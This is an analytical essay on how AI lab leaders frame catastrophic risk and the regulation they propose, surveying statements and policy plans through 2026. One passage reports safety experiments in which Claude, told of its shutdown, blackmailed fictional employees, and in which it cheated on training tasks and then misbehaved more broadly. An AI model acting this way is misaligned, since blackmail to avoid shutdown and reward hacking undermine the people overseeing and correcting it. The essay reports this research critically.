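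Amodei worried that an AI executive who promised cures would sound like a propagandist. He did not expect warnings of catastrophe to look self-serving, but many of his critics suspect that such warnings are a form of advertising.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, gives avoiding doomerism as its first rule for discussing them. Amodei argued that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts. They used language that recalled religion or science fiction, and they demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. In his account, a backlash followed and the issue became polarised. By 2025 politicians were more interested in AI's opportunities than its risks, although the real danger was closer than before. He wanted people to discuss the risks soberly enough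 for their case to survive the next shift in opinion.

Amodei also thought the doomers' central argument was weak. They argue that an AI trained on many different tasks will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and will therefore seize power. He replied that they were mistaking a vague argument about incentives for proof. Anthropic's researchers had found that models inherit a jumble of humanlike personalities from their training text instead of pursuing a single goal. He still feared, less specifically, that a powerful and unpredictable system might turn destructive for any of several strange reasons. He called this a real risk with a measurable probability but did not give a number.

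His history of the backlash is open to dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, blamed organised economic interests rather than the tone of the warnings. If Mowshowitz is right, calmer language would have made little difference, because companies that stood to lose money would have fought regulation anyway. Both explanations can be partly true, and neither writer had a way to measure how much each cause contributed.

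Amodei does not always follow his own advice in the essay. It opens with a scene from *Contact*, a film about alien life. One section takes its title from the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and another from the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. Amodei wrote that he hoped to jolt people awake, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the essay as an attempt to jar readers and provoke a debate. People who saw only the headlines about the 20,000-word essay mostly got its warnings without its qualifications.

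The essay also cites tests of Anthropic's models, whereas Altman had only thought experiments in 2015. When researchers told Claude that they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge of the shutdown, and models from other companies often did the same. In another experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, apparently decided that it was a "bad person", and began to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling it that cheating was welcome.

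Critics call such experiments artificial because researchers set up a situation that invites bad behaviour and then act surprised. Amodei answered that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used real training tasks.

### Hassabis and the leaders who play the risk down

Hassabis usually compares AI with problems that governments already deal with. In October 2023 he said the world should take its risks as seriously as climate change and must not repeat the same delay. In 2025 he compared it to nuclear energy, useful but potentially "terribly destructive". The Future of Life Institute, which collected these remarks, also quotes him calling deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous" and AGI a "handful of years away". In these remarks he sounds more like a senior official than a prophet, though he was willing to contemplate the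 worst outcome when he signed the extinction statement.

Other technology executives choose comparisons that make AI seem ordinary. Jensen Huang told a journalist in 2023 that it was "no different than how microwaves work". Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella said that year that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. In 2018, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. These remarks appear in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a late 2024 survey of what technology bosses had said about extinction.

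Huang's comparison of AI to a microwave is reassuring, but it also relies on a factual claim. He dismissed the danger because, he said, he knew how the technology worked. Amodei holds that developers grow AI models more than they build them, and that researchers are only beginning to work out what happens inside. If Amodei is right, engineers can't explain a frontier model the way they can explain every part of a microwave, and Huang's comparison leaves out the main reason for concern.

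Obsolete argued more broadly from its survey that if talk of extinction served the technology giants, more of their leaders would join in, yet Musk was the only one who had explicitly done so. This is a strong objection to the theory that the whole industry invented the danger to sell products. It is weaker against the suspicion that one company benefits, because a lab known for caution might win customers with warnings that would only hurt a chip seller.

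### Numbers, comparisons, dates and images

When people inside a lab say 10%, they are expressing deep uncertainty, but the figure sounds exact, and outsiders hear it as an intolerable risk, like a 10% chance of a plane crash. Amodei encouraged that reading in June 2026, when he proposed regulating AI as governments regulate aircraft. He has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI at 25%, and no regulator would certify an airliner with that risk. His estimate covers the whole future of the technology rather than the release of one model, so the two risks are not directly comparable, but a listener can't tell that from the number alone. Musk was much vaguer in September 2023, when he told senators there was "some chance – above zero" that AI would kill everyone. That phrase commits him to almost nothing, since it fits a one-in-a-billion chance as well as a one-in-five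 chance.

Comparisons with nuclear war and pandemics convey the scale of the danger and the need for countries to cooperate. But they obscure the fact that private companies are making and selling the dangerous technology, since nuclear weapons belong to states and pandemics are not commercial products. Altman's comparison with the Manhattan Project, in a 2025 podcast, at least included the people who build the technology. He spoke of scientists looking at their creation and asking "what have we done?" But the question sounds as though the decision had already been made, when OpenAI was still deciding what to build next.

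Amodei's June comparison is more useful because it changes with the danger. He wrote that AI now resembles cars, aircraft and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if badly made. He added that the most powerful systems might later, and perhaps soon, resemble nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon. Each stage suggests a different kind of law, so readers can see what he thinks would justify stricter rules.

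Dates create urgency, but lab leaders often hedge them. In October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In January 2026 he said it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. An earliest possible date is hard to prove wrong, and people tend to remember the year and forget the qualification. He left himself more open to being proved wrong in July 2023, when he warned Congress that AI could enable the creation of bioweapons within two or three years. In June 2026, with that period almost over, he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks that had already appeared. The delay doesn't refute him, because he had said only that AI could do it, but sceptics can question him about a specific warning.

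Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" presents a set of technical properties as something a head of state can picture, a large, fast and capable foreign population. When he used the image in 2024, he also described limits on what the geniuses could do. Experiments on living cells take time, some data doesn't exist, chaotic systems are hard to predict, and laws and habits slow everything down. He wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". When he used the image to describe dangers in January 2026, he left out most of these limits, although he did note that the physical world might slow the geniuses down. The number of geniuses is only illustrative, since he imagined 50 million in January and 100 million in June.

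A country has its own government, so the image of a country in a datacenter draws attention to what the AI might want and away from what the company that owns the datacenter might do with it. Amodei did address what owners might do, writing in June that neither governments nor companies could safely be given full control of such a technology.

### Did leaders soften their language as their companies grew?

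In 2024 Obsolete argued that AI lab founders had begun to play down dangers they once discussed freely. It suggested that they did so under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as their companies grew. The dated statements below, taken from Obsolete, the Future of Life Institute and Amodei's essays, only partly support this claim.

| Speaker | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
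| Altman | June 2015: AI will "probably most likely" end the world | November 2023: "I actually don’t think we’re all going to go extinct" | Much softer |
| Altman | May 2023: signs the extinction statement | September 2024: essay on AI's future does not mention extinction | Softer |
| Musk | 2014: AI is humanity's "biggest existential threat" | November 2025: in the long term AI will be in charge, "not humans" | Calmer, but still drastic |
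| Amodei | October 2024: essay on what could go right | January 2026: "Humanity needs to wake up" | Harsher |
| Hassabis | October 2023: as serious as climate change | 2025: could be "terribly destructive" | Little change |
| Pichai | April 2023: humanity may lose control of AI | February 2025: the biggest risk could be missing out | Softer |
| Zuckerberg | 2016: fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid | April 2024: AI models of the next year pose no such risk | Slightly less dismissive |

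Altman fits the claim best. Even so, his 2023 statements are compatible, since a person can want the world to guard against extinction while expecting to survive. Mostly, he became less certain. In a 2025 post he predicted that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable". But he did not always sound cheerful that year. He also made the Manhattan Project remark, and Fortune (2025) reported that in July he agreed with almost all the fears podcaster Theo Von raised, then offered a hopeful vision. That November, OpenAI described the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic and said the whole field might have to slow down to study them.

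Amodei moved the other way. Obsolete had treated *Machines of Loving Grace* as a sign that even he was becoming sunnier as Anthropic grew. But in January 2026, after the company's valuation had risen more than sixfold in about a year, he published his darkest essay, so growth doesn't always soften a leader's language. In a footnote, he wrote that Anthropic had aimed to stay consistent, advocating cautiously whether or not AI risk was politically popular. He ended the essay by saying he was now speaking "more explicitly and with greater urgency". Both statements can be true if Anthropic's approach to policy stayed the same while his language became stronger.

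The effects of growth are also hard to separate from other changes at the time. The companies were gaining investors while their leaders were learning how real models behave, and Obsolete accepted that some leaders might simply have changed their minds. It also guessed that the founders' statements a decade earlier were close to what they believed at the time. That is plausible, since they had less to lose, but Altman was then about to co-found a laboratory, and founders can also use alarm to recruit people.

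The table is biased because writers collect striking quotations, so a leader who says something dramatic once will look softer afterward. A better test would rate everything each leader said in public, year by year, and compare similar occasions, because people speak differently to senators than to podcasters.

### The dispute over tone in 2026

The industry's leaders have long disagreed about how strongly to warn about AI's dangers. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Obsolete cites, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

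In April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and then threatened to kill people at OpenAI's headquarters. Police found a manifesto warning that AI would drive humanity extinct. Days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note that read "no data centers".

Altman responded within hours by publishing a photograph of his husband and their child, hoping to deter the next attacker. He wrote that fear of AI was "justified" but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that putting such ideas into the world has consequences. According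 to Angelo's *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (2026), Lehane wanted companies to explain how AI would benefit people and their families. He criticised "doomers" for their dark view of humanity and mocked optimists who promise everyone a beach house and time to paint watercolours.

Lehane's best argument is that speakers with huge audiences have a responsibility to be careful because they can't choose who hears them. If they say that a technology may kill everyone, a few unstable people may conclude that violence against its makers is self-defence. The accused man's history gives this some support. The NonZero Newsletter reported that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, studied his online posts and concluded that talk of existential risk had shaped his long radicalisation.

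Blaming the tone of company leaders is a much bigger step. The man had other sources of alarm besides chief executives. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, told Fortune that he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence. The Indianapolis note was about data centres and did not mention extinction. Two attacks with different motives can't show whether milder speeches would have prevented either.

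Lehane also complained that extreme predictions had not come true. Angelo offered some support for this complaint, pointing out that American unemployment was still only 4.3% in March 2026. An executive who wrongly predicts mass unemployment gives people a reason to trust his other forecasts less, but jobs figures are not evidence about whether a future AI could escape control.

Platformer objected that Altman and his fellow chief executives had heightened the alarm themselves by talking about AI in existential terms for a decade. It said they were now more convinced than ever that very powerful AI was a few years away, so asking everyone else to calm down seemed strange. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, added that the request was unconvincing from a company that had fought attempts to regulate it.

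OpenAI also had a commercial motive to object to frightening talk. In a memo to staff that month, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, described Anthropic's story as "built on fear" and predicted that OpenAI's positive message would win. A week or so later, Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws that Anthropic offered only to chosen organisations. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then sells bomb shelters for $100 million. He conceded that some of the safety concerns were real. Three years earlier, newspapers had asked whether his own signature on the extinction statement was marketing.

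Amodei replied to this way of thinking in June, without naming Lehane or Altman. He completely rejected the idea, which had begun to circulate in the industry, that AI needed "better marketing". He argued that the public was worried because it correctly saw that the risks were real, not because chief executives weren't cheerful enough. He considered it his duty to be open about those risks, and he thought democracy was working as it should if voters then became concerned and demanded action.

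The argument is strong if the danger is roughly as he describes it. Voters can't hold a company to account for a risk its leaders have decided to stop mentioning, and those leaders see the evidence first. Amodei did not dismiss the violence, and wrote that public concern had to lead to constructive solutions and must not turn into "formless anger and violence".

Amodei and Lehane use different rhetoric, but both criticize doomerism and think some talk about extinction has done harm. Amodei wants speakers to drop the religious imagery and false certainty but keep telling people that AI could kill millions. Lehane wants the companies to spend more time talking about the benefits, which would make the danger a smaller part of what the public hears.

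Amodei's claim that the public understands the risks correctly is also too generous, judging by his own writing. In January he had written that some popular fears, such as those about data centres' water use, were misguided. Somebody has to correct those fears, but when a company tells people its data centres use little water, it is very nearly marketing.

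## What lab leaders ask governments to do

In 2023 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei each told the US Senate that the most powerful AI models should have to meet official safety requirements before release. In 2025 Altman warned senators against requiring companies to seek approval, and Anthropic campaigned for disclosure laws. In June 2026 Amodei again asked for a law that could keep a dangerous model off the market. The table lists the main requests and the warnings that went with them.

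| Date | Speaker | Warning | Request | Rung of the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman | "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" | An agency that licenses powerful models and can withdraw a licence | Power to block a model |
| July 2023 | Amodei | AI may soon help many more people mount a biological attack | A law that makes models pass safety tests before release | Power to block a model |
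| May 2025 | Altman | Regulation could go too far, and America's lead is small | "Sensible regulation that does not slow us down" | None |
| January 2026 | Amodei | "Humanity needs to wake up" | Disclosure laws first, stricter ones if the evidence of danger grows | Disclosure |
| February 2026 | Altman | The world urgently needs safeguards | An international body like the one for atomic energy | Unclear |
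| June 2026 | OpenAI | Loss of control could be catastrophic | Government evaluation before release, without a power to block | Mandatory testing |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Biological risks may come soon, and AI that acts on its own may not be far behind | Outside testing and a government power to block | Power to block a model |
| July 2026 | Hassabis | The race leaves too little "time and space" to get safety right | Voluntary testing that later becomes compulsory, and a joint slowdown if necessary | Below mandatory testing at first, possibly rising to limits on pace |
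| September 2026 | Amodei | AI is starting to build better AI across the industry | Pacing | Limits on pace |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Safety work may not keep up with AI that improves AI | A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement | Limits on pace |

Amodei's requests became weaker after 2023 and then stronger again, so they show a steady increase only if we start counting in January 2026. That month, he combined his darkest essay with one of his mildest requests. A leader can avoid the charge of asking for too little by warning less. Altman's requests also became weaker, but he had softened his warnings too, so in 2025 the two roughly matched.

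### Altman's change on licensing

At a hearing in May 2023, Altman proposed an American or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems. It was his "number one" recommendation for making AI safe, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*.

He was more cautious in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), where he wrote that the government "should consider" a combination of licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". The difference matters because an agency can refuse a licence but can only use a register to see which models exist. Altman did not say where the threshold should lie. He also wanted companies and outsiders to test models before release and the results to be published.

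In May 2025 Altman testified in the Senate again. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairing the hearing, asked how harmful it would be for America to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025).

Cruz's wording made that answer likely, since hardly anyone defends heavy-handed rules. Altman also talked mostly about access to data, chips and customers when he explained his answer, and barely mentioned safety tests. Later he told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good". His answer to a plainer question from Senator Maria Cantwell is more revealing. She asked the four witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, needed to set standards for AI. The other three said yes. Altman said, "I don't think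 we need it. It can be helpful."

Altman told Schatz that he had become more afraid of rules going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works". That explanation describes a change in his view of governments, not of the danger of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* offers a less flattering guess: Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood of Donald Trump's second term. Both explanations may be true. Either way, his 2023 proposal is weak evidence that he was sincere, because OpenAI gave up nothing by making it and he did not defend it once the political mood had changed.

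### Amodei's path from safety tests to disclosure

Amodei's request in July 2023 was at least as strong as Altman's. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he told senators that companies should put each new model through "a rigorous battery of safety tests" while building it and before releasing it. He wanted legislation requiring all models to pass the tests and suggested that NIST oversee it. He wrote that such standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

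Amodei's urgency came from a six-month study of biological weapons. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts asked whether AI could supply the specialised knowledge that an attacker can't find on Google or in textbooks. The models of the time could fill in some of the missing steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated from their progress and saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two or three years.

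Amodei spent much less of the testimony on human extinction. He called such long-term risks "at least potentially real" but found them too abstract and distant to make policy for directly, and he recommended working on nearer dangers as practice. So even his boldest early request did not really address extinction, the gravest risk he had warned about.

By 2025 Anthropic was backing laws that made companies publish their safety practices but didn't require models to pass any tests. When it endorsed one of these, California's SB 53, it also listed improvements it wanted, none of which would have let California stop a release. It wanted companies to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules. It also worried that the law might not cover some powerful models because they took too little computing power to train.

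### The June 2026 plan

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that disclosure alone was no longer enough. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview. His company, Anthropic, reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic (2026) detailed his proposals in its Advanced AI Framework, published with the essay.

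The framework's rules would apply only to large developers. A company would be covered if it builds models that take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, and either has more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53, which partly addresses Anthropic's earlier worry about models the law wouldn't cover.

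These companies would have to test their models for four kinds of danger:

- biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control of an AI system
- automated research and development that could speed up any of the other three.

In 2023 Amodei had suggested that tests could also cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety and copyright. The new plan covered fewer subjects but was stricter about catastrophic risks.

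A company would publish the results of its own tests and, every six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. It would report serious incidents to the government within 15 days. Within six months after the law passed, it would have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, examine the most capable models and publish any disagreement with the company's conclusions.

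Anthropic warned that companies allowed to hire their own evaluators might shop around for a lenient one. It suggested that government agencies rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, especially when the stakes are high. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators so that none depended on one company's money. Amodei also left open the possibility of a government agency doing the evaluations itself.

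If an evaluator concluded that a model posed a significant risk of helping someone make a biological weapon, even with its safeguards on, the agency could seek a fine or stop the company from releasing further large models until it fixed the problem. In an extreme case, the agency could restrict access to a model that customers were already using. It could also act if a company skipped an evaluation, hired an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little time or access.

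Amodei was firmer in his essay about the power to block releases than Anthropic was in its framework. He wrote that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, as they ground unsafe aircraft. Axios described his proposal as a power to block releases from the first day. But Anthropic listed the methods of blocking under "possible approaches", not among its recommendations, and said policymakers could begin with a lighter touch. One optional safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk, so if the company and a competent evaluator both judged a model safe, the agency would have to accept that.

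That safeguard protects companies from political favouritism, a fear Amodei raised in the essay. It also means a legislator could adopt much of the framework and still pass a weaker law than the comparison with aviation suggests.

Loss of control, the danger most closely tied to human extinction, gets the least attention in the half of Anthropic's framework about preparing society. For biology, the company proposed screening orders for synthetic genes, watching for new outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. For cyberattacks, it proposed hardening the software that the internet runs on. It admitted that its ideas for addressing loss of control and automated research were "less developed", and mentioned research into detecting and shutting down AI systems that act outside their developers' control.

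Trump wanted Congress to override state AI laws, which would spare companies from following many sets of rules. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reported that Anthropic opposed this unless Congress passed a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risk, a position that could work against the company's own interests.

### What OpenAI and Hassabis proposed

Eight days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a plan for a federal law. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology annotated it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Khan explained that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not stop the release. If the center missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The federal law would also replace state laws on the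 same risks.

Khan's main worry was that Congress could override state laws at once, while the centre might need years to develop its tests, because there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. In the meantime, companies might face no working state or federal law. OpenAI also left "severe risk" undefined, although much of the plan depends on it.

OpenAI confined the plan to catastrophic dangers and left out privacy, fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. Khan thought this scope was defensible, because catastrophe would come from the dangers it covers, but also convenient, because most regulation that costs AI companies money concerns the harms the plan left out. A company can therefore talk about the gravest possible danger and still propose a law that is fairly easy for it to comply with.

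Demis Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, that AGI was probably only a few years away and that competition was pushing AI forward faster than people could understand it. He proposed a new American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates Wall Street brokers under government supervision.

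At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for cyber and biological dangers, attempts to bypass safeguards, and signs of deception. It would develop the first tests with the companies, then later write secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them to enter the American market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

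Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that he wanted the body running before the end of the year, with a majority of independent members on its board. He set no date for making the tests compulsory, and the essay leaves open who would decide whether they were good enough. The proposal could therefore end up much stricter than OpenAI's, or weaker if the review stays voluntary and nobody has to comply.

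The body would also need legal authority. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission is the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate work to such an organisation and supervise it, so an AI watchdog would probably have to answer to a financial regulator or wait for Congress to pass a new law.

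Altman preferred an international approach. In February 2026 he said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). By July he was proposing a forum led by the United States that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported. Those that complied would therefore get access to products that OpenAI and its rivals sell. He and other executives had pitched the idea to heads of government at the G7 summit in June. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the leaders to accept only if governments and civil society helped set the standards and the results were enforceable.

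Musk, Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark all praised Hassabis's plan, which would initially require nothing of them. Clark called it "excellent".

### If the danger is this great, why ask for so little?

Critics often treat a mild request as proof that a warning is false. Their argument runs like this:

1. The leader says that AI may cause a catastrophe. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.
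2. Anyone who believed this would want governments to reduce the danger a great deal.
3. A disclosure law reduces it only a little. If such a law removed a tenth of the risk, 22.5% would remain.
4. A leader who asks only for disclosure therefore does not believe his own warning.

A lab leader who warns of catastrophe may believe his warning and still not ask for stricter laws. He may think that stricter laws would fail, or he may want them but think that no legislature will pass them. Amodei has given both explanations.

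His practical reason was that a law written in 2023 or 2024, before anyone knew what form the dangers would take, could impose pointless work while missing the real risks. He said this had happened repeatedly with Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules. He wrote that requirements that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the effort of following a fixed list, while some of the biggest risks are not on it.

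Amodei's 2023 testimony weakens this defence. He warned the Senate then about biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that escapes control, so the only new danger on his 2026 list was automated research. He also knew in 2023 that the science of testing was "in its infancy", but he took this as a reason to fund better tests alongside a compulsory regime, rather than to wait. He may have learned from experience that fixed rules work badly, and he did write that Anthropic "ultimately" settled on transparency. But that means he changed his mind about how to respond to uncertainty, which hadn't stopped him from asking for more in 2023.

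The political explanation is that disclosure laws and similar measures "felt like all that was possible". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, independently supports this. It found that the strictest American state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law.

But a leading AI company influences which bills can pass. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had been "deeply reluctant" to support even very modest proposals, and had used its preference for precise, limited rules against bills that were already precise and limited. His example was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risk about which Amodei had publicly expressed mixed feelings. If a company's doubts help weaken or defeat a strong bill, it can't fully excuse its mild requests by pointing out that strong bills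 fail.

Amodei could have accepted disclosure rules in 2025 while telling people that they were a small first step and describing the law he wanted. He did not say plainly that such measures were "not enough" until June 2026, when policymakers had become more willing to act.

### Three readers of the January essay

Mowshowitz thought *The Adolescence of Technology* was good in many ways but asked for too little. In his summary, Amodei was telling readers that AI might kill everyone, but that they must not say so too plainly or ask for anything too demanding. He disliked the phrase "autonomy risks", which sounds much milder than "AI takeover". He also noted that Amodei had ruled out stopping AI or even slowing it substantially, though in 2023 Amodei had said such a step might be necessary.

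He also accused Amodei of misrepresenting people who are more worried. Amodei had written that pessimists assume an AI will pursue one narrow goal with total focus. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known pessimist, replied that writers use a single goal only because it is easier to explain, and that an AI with a hundred goals would still find power useful for nearly all of them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar complaint, which Mowshowitz endorsed. Greenblatt objected to labels such as "quasi-religious" and thought the essay failed to engage with the arguments for the graver view. He also thought it was short-sighted because it hardly considered AI far beyond the "country of geniuses". If an AI much more capable than any human could arrive soon after the first powerful systems, the law Amodei requests, which begins with disclosure and waits for evidence, may leave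 no time to pass a second one. By treating that possibility as a fringe belief, Amodei made his modest request look more adequate.

Mowshowitz conceded that his own side had made mistakes. He thought the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development was one, and that some proposed laws would have applied to models that were too small.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, was impressed by the restraint that annoyed Mowshowitz. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) praised Amodei for admitting uncertainty and insisting on evidence. But he advised policymakers to listen with "healthy skepticism", because Anthropic's fast-rising valuation gave Amodei a large stake in the outcome. He also noted that start-ups dispute the claim that exemptions for small companies spare them the cost of regulation.

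Frazier then used the essay to argue for less regulation of most AI. He cited bills in Utah and Washington that would make AI companions remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to a machine. He thought legislators had little evidence that these reminders would work, and he wanted laws to expire unless someone could show that they worked. Amodei had written the essay to jolt people awake, but its careful tone also helped Frazier, a sceptic of regulation, make his case.

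These are only three readers, and all of them follow AI closely, but they show that the same modest request can make a speaker seem evasive to one person and trustworthy to another.

### Requests and conduct

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is the clearest case of a company asking for regulation in public while trying to weaken it in private. In June 2023, a month after Altman's appeal for licensing, *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed documents in which the company had tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In one, a seven-page paper from September 2022, OpenAI wrote of its main language model at the time, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" (eDiscovery Today, *OpenAI Lobbied*, 2023). *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act* (PYMNTS) reported that OpenAI succeeded in keeping its general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category,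 which carries the strictest duties.

OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views and that the draft law had since changed considerably. The timing also supports its defense, since the paper came eight months before Altman's testimony and concerned a much weaker model than the ones he wanted to license. But OpenAI, like Microsoft and Google, argued that the heaviest duties should fall on businesses that use AI for risky purposes, not on those that build general-purpose models. That principle would exempt builders from the strictest duties however capable their models were, which is hard to reconcile with licensing builders.

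By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was more willing to support specific laws. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, welcomed the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as a basis for a national standard. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and backed four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors and one on biological threats. Supporting a named bill is a firmer commitment than supporting regulation in general, because opponents can check whether the company still supports the bill at the time of the vote.

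In June 2026, the month Amodei asked for a power to block models, a government directive led Anthropic to disable two models for all its customers. According to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), officials cited a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, in Claude Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

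Amodei's plan called for outside evaluation, equal treatment of companies and a chance to challenge the agency in court, so an opponent who said he wanted the government to block models until it blocked his would be too harsh. But the episode shows how much his request depends on the standard a model must meet. A power to block can stop every model or none, depending on that standard, and Anthropic objected when officials set it higher than the company thought reasonable.

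Amodei argued that a company can correct a bad voluntary safety rule more easily than a legislature can correct a bad law. This is true, and his account of wasted effort under the Responsible Scaling Policy gives a good reason to revise such rules. But a company can also drop a voluntary rule because it has become expensive, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether it was fixing a mistake or saving money. This flexibility is therefore also a reason to have laws that a company can't rewrite.

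Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing", without naming a sum, for Anthropic's proposals on AI testing and job losses, which he called first steps "to signal our seriousness". Backing a proposal this way costs money, unlike writing an essay, but a company hoping to profit from a law would also spend money on it, so the promise is only weak evidence of sincerity.

### Marketing, capture or belief

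People who think the warnings are self-serving suspect different motives, and each motive would lead to different requests. If the warnings are just advertising, the company doesn't need any law. If they are meant to delay regulation, the company's leader will ask for rules on future AI systems and resist rules on the products it sells today. If they are meant to shape regulation in the company's favor, the leader will want rules soon that burden rivals more heavily.

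OpenAI's record in 2022 and 2023 fits the theory of delay fairly well. Altman wanted licences for models above an undefined threshold, while the company resisted strict duties for its existing models. Amodei's June plan doesn't fit the theory, because its rules would apply to Claude immediately. Regulatory capture is harder to rule out. Axios noted that the three leading labs already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Amodei's plan would exempt small companies, but one that grew past the threshold would face the full cost just as it began to compete with Anthropic. Khan saw the same danger in OpenAI's blueprint and compared its audits and evaluations to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier.

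Hassabis wrote that official recognition as a "Frontier Lab" would carry "significant prestige", which came close to admitting that regulation could be good publicity. A company that failed to qualify might find it harder to attract customers, even though the rules would not apply to it.

Lab leaders have also mixed warnings with promotion in their testimony. In the introduction to his 2023 testimony about biological attacks, Amodei said Anthropic was proud to have just launched Claude 2. In his own testimony, Altman listed business customers and told senators about a landscaper with dyslexia who had used an AI tool to write better emails and won a $260,000 contract. Such promotion helps explain why listeners hear the warnings as part of a pitch, though it doesn't make the warnings false.

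Some of the warnings came before the products, which is the best reply to the marketing theory. Musk made his remark about the demon and Altman published his blog post on superhuman machines before OpenAI existed, when neither had a chatbot to sell. This is good evidence that they did not invent the fear to promote one, but it does less to explain why they repeated it once they had companies to fund.

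Defenders add that most large technology firms play the risk down, as Obsolete's survey found, which would be odd if fear helped the whole industry. But companies make money in different ways. A reader commenting on the survey quoted an academic paper's argument that OpenAI benefits when people believe powerful models are too dangerous to give away, because it sells access to its own. Meta, which was then giving its models away, had the opposite interest.

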